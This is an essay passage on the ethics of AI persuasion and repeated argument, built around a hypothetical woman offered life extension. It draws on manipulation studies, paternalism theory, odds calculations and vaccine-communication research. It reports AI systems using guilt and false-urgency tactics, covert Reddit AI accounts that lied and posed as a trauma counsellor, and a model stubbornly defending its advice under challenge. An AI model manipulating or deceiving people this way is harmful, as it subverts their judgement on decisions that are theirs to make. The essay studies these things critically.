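Thinking about a claim is different from checking it. Ruth was given 37 claims in 14 minutes, or between two and three a minute. She could probably follow them and see how each bears on her decision, which is real reasoning. But she could not look any of them up, or ask herself what the offerer would have said if the facts had been different. So claims delivered this quickly can engage her reason and still fail to track reasons, because she cannot filter out the false ones.

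This matters less if the claims are all accurate and the offerer has chosen them fairly. Some of the AI systems in the experiments were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. But the people talking to them couldn't tell which kind they were talking to, so their protection depended on whoever had built and instructed the system.

### Manipulative tactics and people who don't argue back

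Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested directly for manipulation in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India to make choices about public policy, investments or health supplements. Some participants discussed the choice with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to push them one way, while others read one-sided information cards. In some conversations, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. In others, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone.

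The team analysed only the policy conversations in this way. In those, 30.3 per cent of the model's replies contained at least one of eight such tactics when it was instructed to use them, and 8.8 per cent still did when it was not. But the extra manipulation often did not make the model more persuasive. On policy, both versions of the model changed people's views more than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two versions. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change, while maligning other groups and sowing doubt about people's surroundings correlated with more. Those correlations are exploratory, and people's resistance may have prompted more guilt trips rather than resulted from them.

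If ordinary-looking argument does most of the persuading, an offerer could drop all eight tactics and lose very little influence over Ruth. The study also gives some reason to doubt that results about politics carry over to her decision, since the model was least effective on health. Its safety training may have made it cautious and dull on that topic, or the health cards, which contained supposed reviews by other users, may have been unusually convincing.

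An argument's persuasiveness also depends on how the listener responds to it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or evening. An AI system always wrote the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to another person. Participants who knew they were talking to an AI argued back less, and the AI persuaded them more.

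Tomaino attributes the AI's advantage to people arguing with it less, because they enjoy changing someone's mind but don't expect to change a machine's. Arguing back makes a person think of more reasons for her own view, which strengthens it. Participants argued more when they were told that the AI was open to persuasion, and its advantage shrank. The advantage disappeared when participants read a message but couldn't reply.

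Arguing less isn't obviously bad, since people who are busy defending themselves often listen badly. But if Ruth doesn't argue back, she may never put her reasons for refusing into words, and those reasons are among the best evidence about whether the treatment suits her. The offerer could encourage her to argue by telling her it might change its mind. That would have to be true, so there would have to be things Ruth could say that would lead it to stop recommending the treatment.

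This tendency may have added to the AI's lead in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Recipients didn't know whether they were talking to a machine, but a 300-word reply in under a second is a fairly strong sign that they were. Such fast replies also leave little time to think of an objection.

People still vary in how far argument moves them. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) reports that many people stayed close to their original opinions even after an AI had argued with them repeatedly. Those who moved more tended to trust AI more, to be more agreeable and outgoing, and to enjoy thinking hard. The last trait fits the idea that AI persuades partly through people's reasoning, and it suggests that being thoughtful would not make Ruth any safer.

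### Effects outside experiments

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects of AI persuasion in the American midterm elections of November 2026 and found almost none, which is surprising if AI systems can out-argue champion debaters. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90 per cent of that, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. One campaign used chatbots to text voters, and only 1.7 per cent of those it targeted replied. Covert foreign operations that used ChatGPT did no better, and some had it write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

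The polls are weak evidence, because many things move an election and an advertisement is not a conversation. The text messages are more revealing. Of the few voters who replied, between 10 and 20 per cent kept talking to the chatbot for an hour or more, far longer than anyone in the experiments. This fits the argument in Simon (2026), *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuades a voter for between $48 and $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with about $100 for traditional campaigning, which is a useful but modest saving.

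Linch describes a case in which AI was very persuasive outside controlled tests. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people post their opinions and invite others to challenge them. The accounts changed more minds than 98 per cent of human users. Raters paid by OpenAI had placed arguments by the same model, GPT-4o, at only about the 78th percentile. The accounts also lied freely, and one posed as a trauma counsellor, so it is hard to say how much of their success came from argument. People came to that forum to have someone argue with them, so the accounts did not have to win their attention.

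Ruth is more like a user of that forum than a voter deleting a text message. She has a decision to make, and the offerer may be her main source of information about it. That makes the experiments a better guide to her position than the elections, though they may be worse in other ways. Their participants volunteered to chat with strangers about policies on which many probably had no fixed view, whereas Ruth has thought for years about how long she wants to live. She also has friends and family to talk to, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that an AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to people the listener already knows and trusts.

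### What the results leave open about stronger persuaders

An AI that could talk almost anyone into almost anything would need some advantage over present systems besides making more claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found that increasing the number of claims from about 12 to about 37 made the AI roughly four points more persuasive. They fitted persuasiveness to the logarithm of the number of claims. If that pattern held, another four points would take more than 100 claims, which nobody could read in a quarter of an hour.

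A much stronger persuader might instead find the one consideration that would convince Ruth and state it in a single sentence. The experiments don't show that any present system can do this. When limited to human speed and length, the AI was no more persuasive than a coached debater, so it presumably wasn't choosing its arguments much better either. A limit on speed and length that works well against today's systems might therefore do nothing against a system that could find the one argument it needed.

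In the draft *Sophistry on Steroids?*, the philosopher Robin McKenna argues that people evolved to be wary of anyone who might not have their interests at heart, and that there may be limits to how persuadable they are. McKenna was writing when AI seemed only about as persuasive as ordinary people, and later results have made that part of the argument out of date. The point about wariness still holds, but wariness is a response to signs of bad faith, and a well-meaning offerer would show few of them.

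### What Ruth learns when an argument convinces her

Suppose, as before, that Ruth is 30 per cent confident that the treatment would be good for her by her own standards. She then hears the offerer's argument and finds it entirely convincing. How confident should she be now?

How much weight she should give to having been convinced depends on how often the offerer would have convinced her if the treatment had been bad for her. If she began with a 30 per cent belief that the treatment was good for her, her odds were 3 to 7. By Bayes' rule, she should multiply those odds by the chance that the offerer would convince her if the treatment were good for her, divided by the chance that it would convince her if the treatment were bad.

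Take an arguer who convinces people in 60 per cent of good cases and 20 per cent of bad ones, which might describe a capable doctor. The ratio is 3, so Ruth's odds become

(3 ÷ 7) × (60 ÷ 20) = 9 ÷ 7,

or 9 chances in 16, which is about 56 per cent. Now take one who convinces people in 99 per cent of good cases and 98 per cent of bad ones. The ratio is barely above 1, and her confidence stays at about 30 per cent. Finally, take an arguer who is just as skilled but is known to win acceptance in 99 per cent of good cases and only 1 per cent of bad ones, because it doesn't press a case it believes to be wrong for the person. The ratio is 99, and her confidence should rise to about 98 per cent.

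| Arguer convinces her if the offer is | good | bad | Her confidence if it convinces her | Her confidence if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable doctor | 60% | 20% | 56% | 18% |
| Unrestrained superhuman arguer | 99% | 98% | 30% | 18% |
| Restrained superhuman arguer | 99% | 1% | 98% | under 1% |

The two superhuman arguers could say the same words to Ruth, and she could find them equally compelling. The difference between 30 per cent and 98 per cent comes from how much she trusts each arguer's policy, given what she knows about how that arguer behaves when the offer is bad.

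She won't know which kind of offerer she is dealing with. If she thinks the two superhuman arguers are equally likely, whether or not the treatment suits her, a convincing argument should raise her confidence that it does from 30 per cent to only 46 per cent. If she is 90 per cent sure that the offerer restrains itself, her confidence should rise to about 80 per cent. She has to be at least 57 per cent sure of the offerer's restraint before its most convincing argument should lead her to think the treatment is more likely than not to be good for her. She can't get that assurance from the conversation, and would need something like a record of people whom the offerer had advised against the treatment.

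One might object that this overlooks Ruth's ability to examine the steps of the argument, rather than just observe that it has convinced her. If the offerer gave her a mathematical proof, she could check each line. No amount of skill would produce a valid proof of something false, so she wouldn't need to trust the offerer.

The objection is correct, and the calculation allows for it. If Ruth can check an argument well, an offerer with a bad case will seldom convince her, and the figure for bad cases will be low because of her ability rather than the offerer's restraint. But she can't check most of what bears on her decision the way she could check a proof. She can't verify what the evidence shows about people thirty years after treatment, or notice a consideration nobody has mentioned. The recipients in Hackenburg and colleagues' study could hardly tell true claims from false ones in ordinary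 political argument. Where Ruth can't check, she is relying on the offerer's policy, whether or not she realises it.

If she does have good grounds to trust that policy, she hardly needs the argument as evidence. The restrained offerer could just say "I think this would be good for you", and she should be about as confident as if it had argued for an hour. An argument could still help her understand why the treatment suits her. She could then explain her decision to her granddaughter, and she would notice if those reasons stopped applying.

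### Refusing to follow an argument one can't answer

Ruth might hear the offerer out, admit that she can't find anything wrong with what it says, and still refuse. Scott Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013) defends something very like this seemingly stubborn response. Alexander begins with a friend in business who complained that he couldn't find people to hire with the basic skill of believing arguments, meaning accepting a valid argument's conclusion even when it is unpopular or inconvenient.

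Alexander came to think that lacking this skill may be a good thing. He had read books of fringe ancient history and found them convincing, then found the rebuttals convincing, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He concluded that a skilled author could convince him of almost anything in a field he knew little about. If false arguments would seem as good to him as true ones, then how good an argument seems is no evidence that it is true, and he should keep the opinion he started with.

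The second row of the table shows this case. In a group of 100 people in Ruth's position, the treatment would suit 30. If all 100 ignored the offerer and refused, 70 would choose correctly. If they accepted whenever an unrestrained offerer convinced them, only about 31 would. Ignoring such an offerer and refusing is a much better policy, even though each person would lose the argument.

With the capable doctor, however, following convincing arguments leads 74 people out of 100 to the right choice, so ignoring them makes the choices slightly worse overall. With the restrained superhuman arguer, following them leads 99 to the right choice, and ignoring them means nearly 30 people go without decades they would have been glad to have. Resistance is therefore reasonable only against a particular kind of arguer. If Ruth resisted every good argument, she could never learn anything from anyone who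 knew more than she did.

Distrusting the offerer's skill gives Ruth a reason to discount what it says, but it doesn't justify avoiding other evidence or make her original opinion more likely to be right. If she refuses because she expects to be frail, she can meet some treated people who are 95. Without this limit, distrust of skilled persuaders could excuse dogmatism. Someone who thinks the earth is flat could also say that clever people can argue for anything, but he is usually refusing to look at available evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's cleverness.

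She should be careful about arguing with the offerer to test its case. MIT Sloan describes a study of consultants at Boston Consulting Group who tried to check an AI model's advice on a business problem by challenging it. The model defended its original answer harder the more they pushed. The article recommends checking an AI's output outside the conversation that produced it. A better arguer would probably concede small points, which might be even more misleading.

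Resistance seems most reasonable when Ruth's objection is that a life should end at seventy-odd. There is no group of treated people she can visit to find out whether that is true. McKenna points out that most disputed questions have good arguments for several incompatible conclusions, so a sufficiently skilled arguer will always have one available. The offerer could presumably make an equally impressive case that seventy years is plenty. If Ruth knows this, she has little reason to give up a view she has held for decades because she lost a single debate about it.

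An offerer that respects her therefore can't treat her inability to answer its argument as proof that something is wrong with her refusal. She may have no answer only because the offerer is so good at arguing.

### The case for skilled honest argument

None of this implies that the offerer does wrong by arguing well. If it says only what it has good grounds to believe, includes the reasons against the treatment, and explains everything with extraordinary clarity, it is hard to see what Ruth could complain about. If it deliberately explained things badly to avoid being too persuasive, she would have to make a grave decision with a poorer understanding of it.

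McKenna's draft argues that someone who changes her mind after thinking about a chatbot's good arguments is not being irrational, because she is updating her beliefs on new evidence. AI systems make mistakes, but so do people, and people also lie. A well-informed, trustworthy friend might be better to talk to, but few people have one for every subject.

Superhuman persuasion might even be largely honest. Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that it is easiest to persuade someone to do something when it really is in her interests, because one can then show her true evidence that it is. Binder's example is Lyndon Johnson, who became powerful in the United States Senate although many senators disliked and distrusted him. Johnson learned what each of them wanted and kept finding deals, such as swaps of committee seats, that benefited both them and him. An AI that was far better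 at finding such deals would be far more persuasive than any human without needing to deceive anyone.

Binder also warns that each person might gain from a deal while preferring that the AI not become so powerful. Anyone who refused would lose the whole benefit and do almost nothing to stop everyone else from accepting. McKenna has a related fear that the few organisations able to run persuasive AI on a large scale could come to dominate the supply of arguments everyone relies on. These are serious objections to letting such a system argue with millions of people, but they aren't objections on Ruth's behalf, since she could get exactly what she wants from her own conversation.

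An objection on Ruth's behalf would have to be about how the offerer chooses what to say. McKenna compares AI systems to the sophists of ancient Greece, or at least to their reputation, because a language model will argue for almost any conclusion on request. An offerer might have a thousand sound arguments for the treatment and pick the one it predicts will persuade her. Every word could be true, but by Klenk's account the offerer would still be manipulating her, because it chose the argument for its effect. If it instead gave her the reasons it thought the treatment would suit her, and would withdraw its advice if she showed that they didn't apply, its skill would only make her reasons clearer to her.

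Honest argument of that kind does not wrong Ruth, however skilled it is. She may still be right not to be persuaded, because she can't see how the offerer chose its arguments and she knows from the odds how much depends on that choice. The two could therefore disagree without either being at fault.

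## Repeated argument after a refusal

Ruth has heard the offerer's whole case, could not rebut it, and still said no. A week later the offerer calls again, politely and with accurate facts, wanting to go over the evidence once more. If its honest argument did not wrong her the first time, it is not obvious why a second or thirtieth call would, since each call taken alone may be just like the first.

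John Stuart Mill might have allowed an AI to keep arguing after a refusal. Cholbi points out that Mill, in some of his remarks, rules out compulsion and control as ways of getting people to act better, but permits reasoning, persuading and even entreating. But Mill had in mind human persuaders, who eventually get tired or leave.

### When giving reasons is paternalistic

In *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, Tsai (2014) argued that one person can treat another paternalistically just by giving her reasons. He said this happens when the persuader offers reasons because he distrusts her ability to weigh what bears on her own good, and when offering them conveys that distrust to her and intrudes on a decision that is hers to make.

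The offerer's first conversation with Ruth need not meet any of these conditions, because she hadn't heard the evidence and telling her about it implied nothing more than that. By the third call, the most natural explanation is that the offerer thinks she hasn't weighed the evidence properly, and she will probably notice this however courteous the call is.

Tsai was mainly interested in advice that comes too early, before someone has had a chance to think for herself. *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online* (Mitchell and Douglas 2024) says more about advice that comes too late. In its example, Bertha is deciding whether to end an unplanned pregnancy, and Alice, an acquaintance, has good reasons for one option and is keen to share them. If Alice speaks up before Bertha decides, she implies that Bertha is likely to choose badly. Mitchell and Douglas consider it a greater insult to wait until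 Bertha has made a firm decision, because that implies she has already chosen badly. Advice at that point may also leave Bertha doubting a decision that was right for her.

The internet makes this more common. Mitchell and Douglas imagine that Bertha wants to think alone for a while, but her browsing reveals that she has a decision to make. A recommendation algorithm then fills her feed with posts by an influencer she feels she knows, all arguing for the same option. The algorithm selects posts that will get a response, regardless of whether it is a near-stranger's place to advise her.

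Marin (2024) replies in *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful* that the environment makes the persuasion wrongful. If so, the offerer's private calls are less objectionable. But Alice could wrong Bertha in much the same way while talking over a garden fence, so the environment can't be the whole explanation.

Davis (2017), in *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, agrees with Tsai that giving reasons can be disrespectful, but thinks the wrong lies in acting against the person's will. This seems to better explain what would be wrong with many of the offerer's calls. The offerer might think very highly of Ruth's judgement, and call because she is one of the few people who can follow the argument. If she has asked it to stop, she can still complain that it called against her will, even though it doesn't distrust her judgement.

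Davis's view also shows that refusing the treatment is different from refusing to discuss it. Ruth can turn down the treatment and still be happy to talk about it, or she can say that she has decided and doesn't want to discuss it again. Ringing her about it next week goes against her will only in the second case. Even then it may be justified, since a friend who tells a heavy drinker what he doesn't want to hear is often right to do it. But the offerer, like the friend, would need a good reason to override the request.

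Bondy (2024), in *Can Rational Persuasion Be Epistemically Paternalistic?*, objects that Tsai's central case falls short of ideal rational persuasion. This may defend rational persuasion against Tsai's criticism, but it does little to excuse the offerer, because a call that tells Ruth she is a poor judge of her own life is just as insulting whether or not it counts as ideal rational persuasion.

Another objection is that stopping can also be insulting. *The Ethics of Persuasion* (Galley, 2026) describes David, a professor on his way to lecture about vaccine misinformation, who meets Rebecca, a pregnant waitress, at a diner. Rebecca thinks the government has falsified the science. David has all the evidence with him but keeps quiet because he thinks she cannot weigh it. Galley argues that this is paternalistic because David is managing Rebecca instead of reasoning with her.

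Galley seems right about David, but his point doesn't require the offerer to keep ringing Ruth. Stopping because she asked shows her no disrespect, whereas giving up because it has written her off as irrational shows her the same disrespect that David showed Rebecca. Galley also criticises persuaders who expect people to appreciate their reasons but leave them no room to argue back. The offerer would come close to this by calling a fifth time if nothing Ruth said in the first four calls had made any difference to it.

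### New reasons and the same reasons again

Suppose Ruth refused because she expected to be frail, and the offerer calls to tell her about a new study of treated people aged 95. She has a reason to hear about it, and she might be annoyed to learn later that the offerer had kept it from her.

Under Bayes' rule, the same argument should change Ruth's confidence only once. If she understood it the first time, hearing it again tells her nothing new about whether the treatment suits her, so her confidence should stay the same. If she says yes after the sixth hearing, something other than the evidence must have changed. She may have finally grasped a point she had missed, or her life may have changed so that the old reasons now matter more. Those would be good grounds for a yes, but she may also just be tired of the subject.

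The offerer therefore needs to consider whether Ruth had already taken a reason into account when she refused. Rewording a reason doesn't make it new. A rule of returning only with a new reason would restrict a human persuader quite a lot, because most people run out of arguments. An offerer that argues far better than any human might never run out. It could save up forty sound arguments and keep contacting her every week without repeating itself. But an argument that the offerer had from the start and held back is only a pretext for calling. A study that came out after she refused is a much better reason to call.

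Repeatedly arguing with someone can be objectionable even when the arguments are new. Suppose Martin, a vegetarian, argues with his colleague Joan every lunchtime that she should stop eating meat. He is honest and open about what he is doing, his reasons are good, he listens to her replies, and he never picks a day when she is tired. Joan has resisted him without difficulty for a year. It is hard to call this manipulation, but by now she surely has a complaint against him.

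A 2003 article by the philosopher Marcia Baron offers a way to explain this. It treats manipulativeness as the vice of going too far in influencing other people. The opposite vice is being too reluctant to influence them, as when a host lets a drunk guest drive home without objecting. The virtue between the two involves knowing when to influence someone, for what ends, and by what means. Martin's means are fine, but he has no sense of when to leave Joan alone. It seems simpler to say that manipulation is one of several ways to go too far in influencing others. Otherwise Martin would have the vice of manipulativeness although he has never manipulated anyone, which would be odd.

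Repeated argument is especially intrusive when it concerns a belief that is part of how someone sees herself. Marshall's *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful* is about political beliefs that people keep largely for personal reasons, such as loyalty to friends and family, but also take as a sign of their own good judgement. Ruth's view that a life should end at about seventy could easily be like this if, for example, she and her late husband had agreed on it and he had died at 72.

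Marshall argues that a persuader then has three options, each disrespectful unless something excuses it. The offerer could ignore what the belief means to Ruth, which would be insensitive. It could tell her that she believes it out of loyalty to her husband, which would be uncivil. Or it could work on that loyalty without mentioning it, which would treat her feelings as a means of controlling her. Marshall thinks persuasion may still be justified overall, though the persuader may have something to make up for afterwards. Repetition makes the offerer's position worse, because once it has presented the evidence several times and failed, it has little left to work on except her feelings about her husband.

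### Wearing someone down

Nagging works by making it unpleasant to keep refusing, so it fits accounts of manipulation as pressure better than accounts of it as trickery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Cholbi's suggestion that someone whose resistance has worn down may form a faulty intention, one that doesn't reflect her considered values. This might help the trickery view explain nagging.

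But giving in to nagging can be sensible. Suppose Ruth values the treatment at −30 and the irritation of each call at −1. She does better to refuse if she expects 20 more calls, but to accept if she expects 40. Like Taylor, who drank to keep his cheap room, she has then made no mistake by accepting, yet the offerer has got her to accept something she still doesn't want.

The repeated calls also change what the offerer is proposing. At first Ruth lost nothing by refusing, but now she gets an irritating phone call every week until she accepts. Refusing therefore leaves her worse off than if the offerer had never approached her. The calls have the same structure as a threat, although for most people they are far too mild to count as coercion.

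One way to tell whether the offerer has persuaded Ruth or worn her down is to ask what she would say if she believed its promise never to raise the subject again, whatever her answer. If she would still say yes, she has accepted the treatment, but if she would say no with relief, she agreed only to end the calls.

Whether repeated calls feel like pressure depends on more than how many there are. *Parents' and informal caregivers' experiences of accessing childhood vaccination services*, a review of British studies, found that some parents welcomed vaccination reminders while others felt pressured to comply. Ruth, who has thought about it and said no, may object to a second reminder, while someone who keeps forgetting to book an appointment may be grateful for a tenth.

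### How small chances add up

Nagging is not the only way that repetition can produce a yes. Suppose the calls don't bother Ruth at all, but her mood varies, and on any given call there is a 2 per cent chance that she will accept. If the calls are independent, the chance that she refuses all of the first *n* is 0.98 multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance that she has accepted by then is

1 − 0.98ⁿ.

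The chance that she has accepted is about 51 per cent after 35 calls and about 87 per cent after 100. At one call a week, she would more likely than not accept within eight months, and very probably within two years, even if the offerer became no more persuasive. If her chance of accepting were only 1 per cent per call, reaching 51 per cent would take about 70 calls.

This happens because the offerer keeps asking until Ruth says yes. If it asked her 100 times and recorded every answer, it would expect about 98 refusals and 2 acceptances, and nobody would conclude from that record that she wanted the treatment. If it stops at the first yes instead, the same inclinations give an 87 per cent chance that she accepts within 100 requests. A rule that made her first no final would be biased toward refusal, but it would usually match what she says on most days.

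The calculation holds only if each call is independent and Ruth's chance of accepting never changes. Real refusals are more stubborn. If half of all people had a 4 per cent chance of accepting at each call and the other half would never accept, the average chance at the first call would still be 2 per cent, but only 38 per cent would have accepted after 35 calls. More calls could never raise that share above 50 per cent, so firm views do protect people, but only those who would never accept at any call.

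Repetition also makes a yes weaker evidence that the treatment suits the person who accepts it. Suppose the treatment suits 30 people in 100, and each of them has a 4 per cent chance of accepting on any call, while everyone else has a 1 per cent chance.

| Calls so far | Have accepted | Of those who accepted, it suits | Of those still refusing, it doesn't suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 63% | 71% |
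| 35 | 44% | 52% | 87% |
| 100 | 74% | 40% | 98% |
| 300 | 97% | 31% | over 99% |

People who accept at the first call are twice as likely to be suited to the treatment as people in general. After 300 calls, those who have accepted are hardly more likely to be suited to it than people picked at random, because nearly everyone has accepted. Refusal becomes very good evidence that the treatment doesn't suit someone. By the hundredth call, 98 per cent of the people still refusing are right to refuse. An offerer that wanted the treatment to go only to people it suits should have stopped long before then, and it has less reason to ring Ruth again each time she refuses.

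Things look quite different if people can change their minds after accepting. Suppose the good is something they receive month by month, such as a course of injections. Each month 2 per cent of the people without it accept, and 18 per cent of the people who have it withdraw. The share who have it, *x*, settles where the two flows are equal:

0.02 × (1 − *x*) = 0.18 × *x*, so *x* = 0.02 ÷ 0.20 = 10 per cent.

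Most people would still accept at some point, but only one in ten would have the good at any given time, which seems a much fairer picture of how many want it. This depends on the offerer leaving people alone when they try to withdraw. If it argued with them so effectively that only 0.5 per cent left each month, 80 per cent would end up with the good. None of this protects Ruth, whose treatment is irreversible. If the offerer may keep asking, agreeing once would commit her permanently, no matter how often she had refused.

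### Doctors who don't take the first no

Doctors who recommend childhood vaccines often meet refusals, and most then try to change the parents' minds. In *Childhood vaccinations*, a 2016 survey in Italy, 97.8 per cent of paediatricians said they do this.

Opel, Heritage and colleagues (2013), in *The Architecture of Provider-Parent Vaccine Discussions at Health Supervision Visits*, recorded what happens when clinicians keep arguing for vaccines after a parent refuses. The researchers videotaped 111 vaccine discussions between parents and 16 Seattle-area clinicians at check-ups for children aged 1 to 19 months. They deliberately recruited extra vaccine-hesitant parents, so half of the parents in the study had scored as hesitant on a questionnaire. To keep participants from changing their behaviour, the researchers told them only that the study was about how parents and clinicians communicate.

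Thirty-eight parents resisted the recommendation. Some refused outright, but the researchers also counted milder responses, such as "I don't know" and "That's a lot of shots". In 19 cases the clinician dropped the matter or suggested a compromise, such as spreading the shots out. In the other 19 the clinician pressed the original recommendation, often with a remark as simple as "He really needs these shots". Nine of those 19 parents then accepted straight away, including 6 of the 8 who had not scored as hesitant but only 3 of the 11 who had.

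*The Influence of Provider Communication Behaviors on Parental Vaccine Acceptance* (Opel, Mangione-Smith and colleagues, 2015) used the same recordings. By the end of the visit, 14 of the parents who resisted had accepted every vaccine, and clinicians had pressed 13 of those 14. Parents whom clinicians had pressed did not rate their visits significantly lower than the other parents who resisted did.

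These results suggest that a second attempt can change many minds without causing much resentment. But clinicians may have pressed mainly the parents they expected to give way, and the link between pressing and acceptance was no longer statistically clear after the researchers adjusted for differences between families. The study also provides little evidence about firm refusals. According to the 2015 paper, none of the 14 had refused outright, which is hard to reconcile with the 2013 figures on which parents the clinicians pressed.

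Other observational studies found similar results. *Parent Provider Communication of HPV Vaccine Hesitancy* (2018) analysed 43 recorded visits in Dallas by undecided parents of adolescents. The Nation's Health reported that 17 of 18 adolescents got the vaccine that day when the clinician simply persisted, and none did when the clinician simply gave way. Hofstetter, Robinson and colleagues (2017) found that pressing parents also seemed to increase acceptance of flu vaccine, again without lowering their ratings of the visit.

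A randomised trial, *Tiered Clinician Vaccine Communication Strategy to Improve Childhood Vaccine Uptake* (Opel, Robinson and colleagues, 2025), was less encouraging. It studied 937 parents with negative views of vaccines at 24 clinics in Washington and Colorado. Staff at half of the clinics learned to open by assuming that the child would have the vaccines and, if a parent resisted, to use motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that uses questions to draw out a person's own reasons for changing. At these clinics 22 per cent of the children had every vaccine on time, compared with 18 per cent at the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The gain was clearer in Washington, but there was none in Colorado.

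The trial is better evidence than the recordings because the researchers assigned clinics at random, though it tested a package of training and not persistence alone. The studies make it plausible that following up a doubtful answer once or twice can help, at least with parents who aren't strongly opposed. They don't show that weekly calls would have the same effect, or that parents would tolerate them.

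The doctors also have a justification that the offerer lacks. Parents are deciding for a child, and an unvaccinated child can infect others, whereas Ruth is deciding only for herself. Opel and colleagues note in the 2013 paper that conflict with reluctant parents takes an emotional toll on clinicians, which presumably keeps many of them from persisting for long. An AI system that could make a million calls a day without tiring would not have that reason to stop.

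### The case for asking again

Respecting Ruth's judgement can't require holding her for ever to her first answer, because people change and a single refusal may rest on a mistake. She might have said no on a bad afternoon, or the week after a friend's funeral, or because she misheard how the treatment works. If the offerer took that refusal as final, she could lose several decades that she would have been glad to have.

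Asking Ruth why she refused may also reveal a reason that more argument would miss. *Recognising and Addressing Vaccine Hesitancy That Is Not Always Directly Voiced* (2026) describes parents who ask whether a vaccine could wait a few months. The clinician answers correctly, with the schedule and the data, and never finds out that the parents are worried. An offerer could answer Ruth's question about side effects perfectly and never learn that she dreads clinics.

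It can ask in a way that leaves her in control. *Communicating with parents about vaccination* (Leask, Kinnersley and colleagues, 2012) gives a sample conversation in which a mother says she has looked into vaccines and decided against them. The health professional asks whether they can talk it through "so I understand your decision", and she agrees. Davis would not object to the conversation that follows, because the mother wants to have it.

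In *Parents' and Health Professionals' Attitudes to Advancing Primary MMR Vaccine Administration*, nurses who visit families at home describe dropping the subject of vaccination when parents say they have taken a stand and won't discuss it. The nurses want to stay on good terms with families who may need their help with other things. The offerer has a similar reason to stop, because it can't tell Ruth about the new study if she no longer answers its calls.

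The case for asking again is stronger when more of the refusals are mistakes. Suppose a treatment suits 30 people in 100, and the capable doctor from the earlier example convinces 60 per cent of those it suits and 20 per cent of the others. After one conversation, 68 people have refused, 12 of them mistakenly. If the doctor talks to all 68 again with the same success rates, about 7 of the 12 will accept, but so will about 11 of the 56 who were right to refuse. If wrongly accepting is as bad as wrongly refusing, the second conversation does more harm than good.

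If the treatment suited 70 people in 100 instead, 52 would refuse the first time, and 28 of them would be mistaken. A second conversation would then persuade about 17 people who should accept and only 5 who shouldn't. With a doctor this good, asking again is worthwhile if more than a quarter of the people who refused were mistaken. To justify asking again, an offerer therefore needs to estimate how often refusals like Ruth's are mistakes. It can't base that estimate on the assumption that everyone who turns down decades of life is confused.

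The same defence applies to people who accept. They change too, and a bad afternoon or a misheard fact can lead someone to accept as easily as to refuse. An offerer that went back to Ruth because it wanted her to decide well would also go back to people who had said yes, before the nurse arrived, to ask whether they were sure. If it returns only to people who refused, its real reason can't be a concern about mistakes.

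## Whether freedom to refuse is enough when almost everyone accepts

Suppose the offerer uses all these methods at once. It books the nurse for a week when Ruth is unlikely to cancel, describes the treatment in the words that appeal to her most, leads with the argument she will find hardest to answer, and calls on the evening when she is most likely to agree. It does the same for 999 other people, tailoring the letter, argument and evening to each. It tells no lies and threatens nobody, and anyone can cancel by replying "no" to a text message. Of the 1,000 people, 990 accept.

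None of these methods has to be overwhelming by itself. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI systems persuaded 48 per cent of the people who had opposed a policy. If the offerer had seven separate methods, and each persuaded 48 per cent of the people still refusing, about 1 per cent (0.52⁷) would refuse to the end. In practice, people who had resisted six methods would be harder to persuade than those facing the first, so the offerer would need more methods or better ones. But the offerer is also far more persuasive than the systems in those experiments.

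Libertarian paternalism requires that people remain free to choose otherwise and can do so easily. The offerer has met that condition, but whether it has also served the condition's purpose depends on why the freedom to refuse matters.

### What the option to refuse is for

The option to refuse can protect people from an offerer's mistakes, but only if they use it. Suppose 1,000 people are offered a treatment that is wrong for 100 of them, and ten people refuse. Even if all ten are among those 100, the other 90 accept a treatment that is wrong for them.

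The offerer can also learn from refusals that it may be wrong, but it learns very little from ten cancellations when it has used all its skill to prevent them.

A high acceptance rate isn't necessarily suspicious, though. If a dentist offered free pain relief to 1,000 people with toothache, 990 might accept without any persuasion. But a patient allergic to the drug would refuse it, whereas most of the people whom Ruth's treatment doesn't suit said yes anyway.

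### Sunstein's choice engines

In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2025) defends "choice engines", AI systems that would guide people individually while leaving their options open. A person tells the engine something about herself and what she wants, and it recommends one option or a few. For example, she might want a laptop that costs less than $1,200, weighs under three pounds and runs for eight hours.

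A more ambitious engine would also correct the buyer's mistakes. She might reject an efficient car that costs $800 more today but saves $8,000 over ten years, because present bias leads her to give the $800 too much weight. An AI system need not share that bias. It could mark the efficient car as best for her and show her the others if she asked.

Much of the argument rests on the premise that influencing everyone in the same way works badly because people differ. Sunstein cites evidence that calorie labels have more effect on people with good self-control than on the people who need help. Some households would pay not to receive reports on their energy use, and people in one large sample would pay an average of about a dollar to avoid seeing graphic warnings on sugary drinks. So influence can push people in the right direction on average and still make them worse off overall. A system that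 knew each person could leave alone those who don't need to be influenced.

Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, says that choice engines can respect people's autonomy and dignity while helping them overcome poor information and biases. He wants people to keep a high degree of free choice because they care about different things. He warns that self-interested or ignorant people might run the engines, and that the engines might deceive or manipulate users, so he thinks the law must provide safeguards.

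This is a good case for helping Ruth if she refuses because she expects to be frail, since an engine could show her how treated people of her build and medical history have fared. It is a much weaker case if she refuses because she thinks a life should end at seventy-odd. The laptop engine accepts the buyer's three-pound limit and searches within it. An engine that accepted Ruth's view of a good lifespan in the same way would advise her to refuse, and it could recommend the treatment only by counting her view as a bias.

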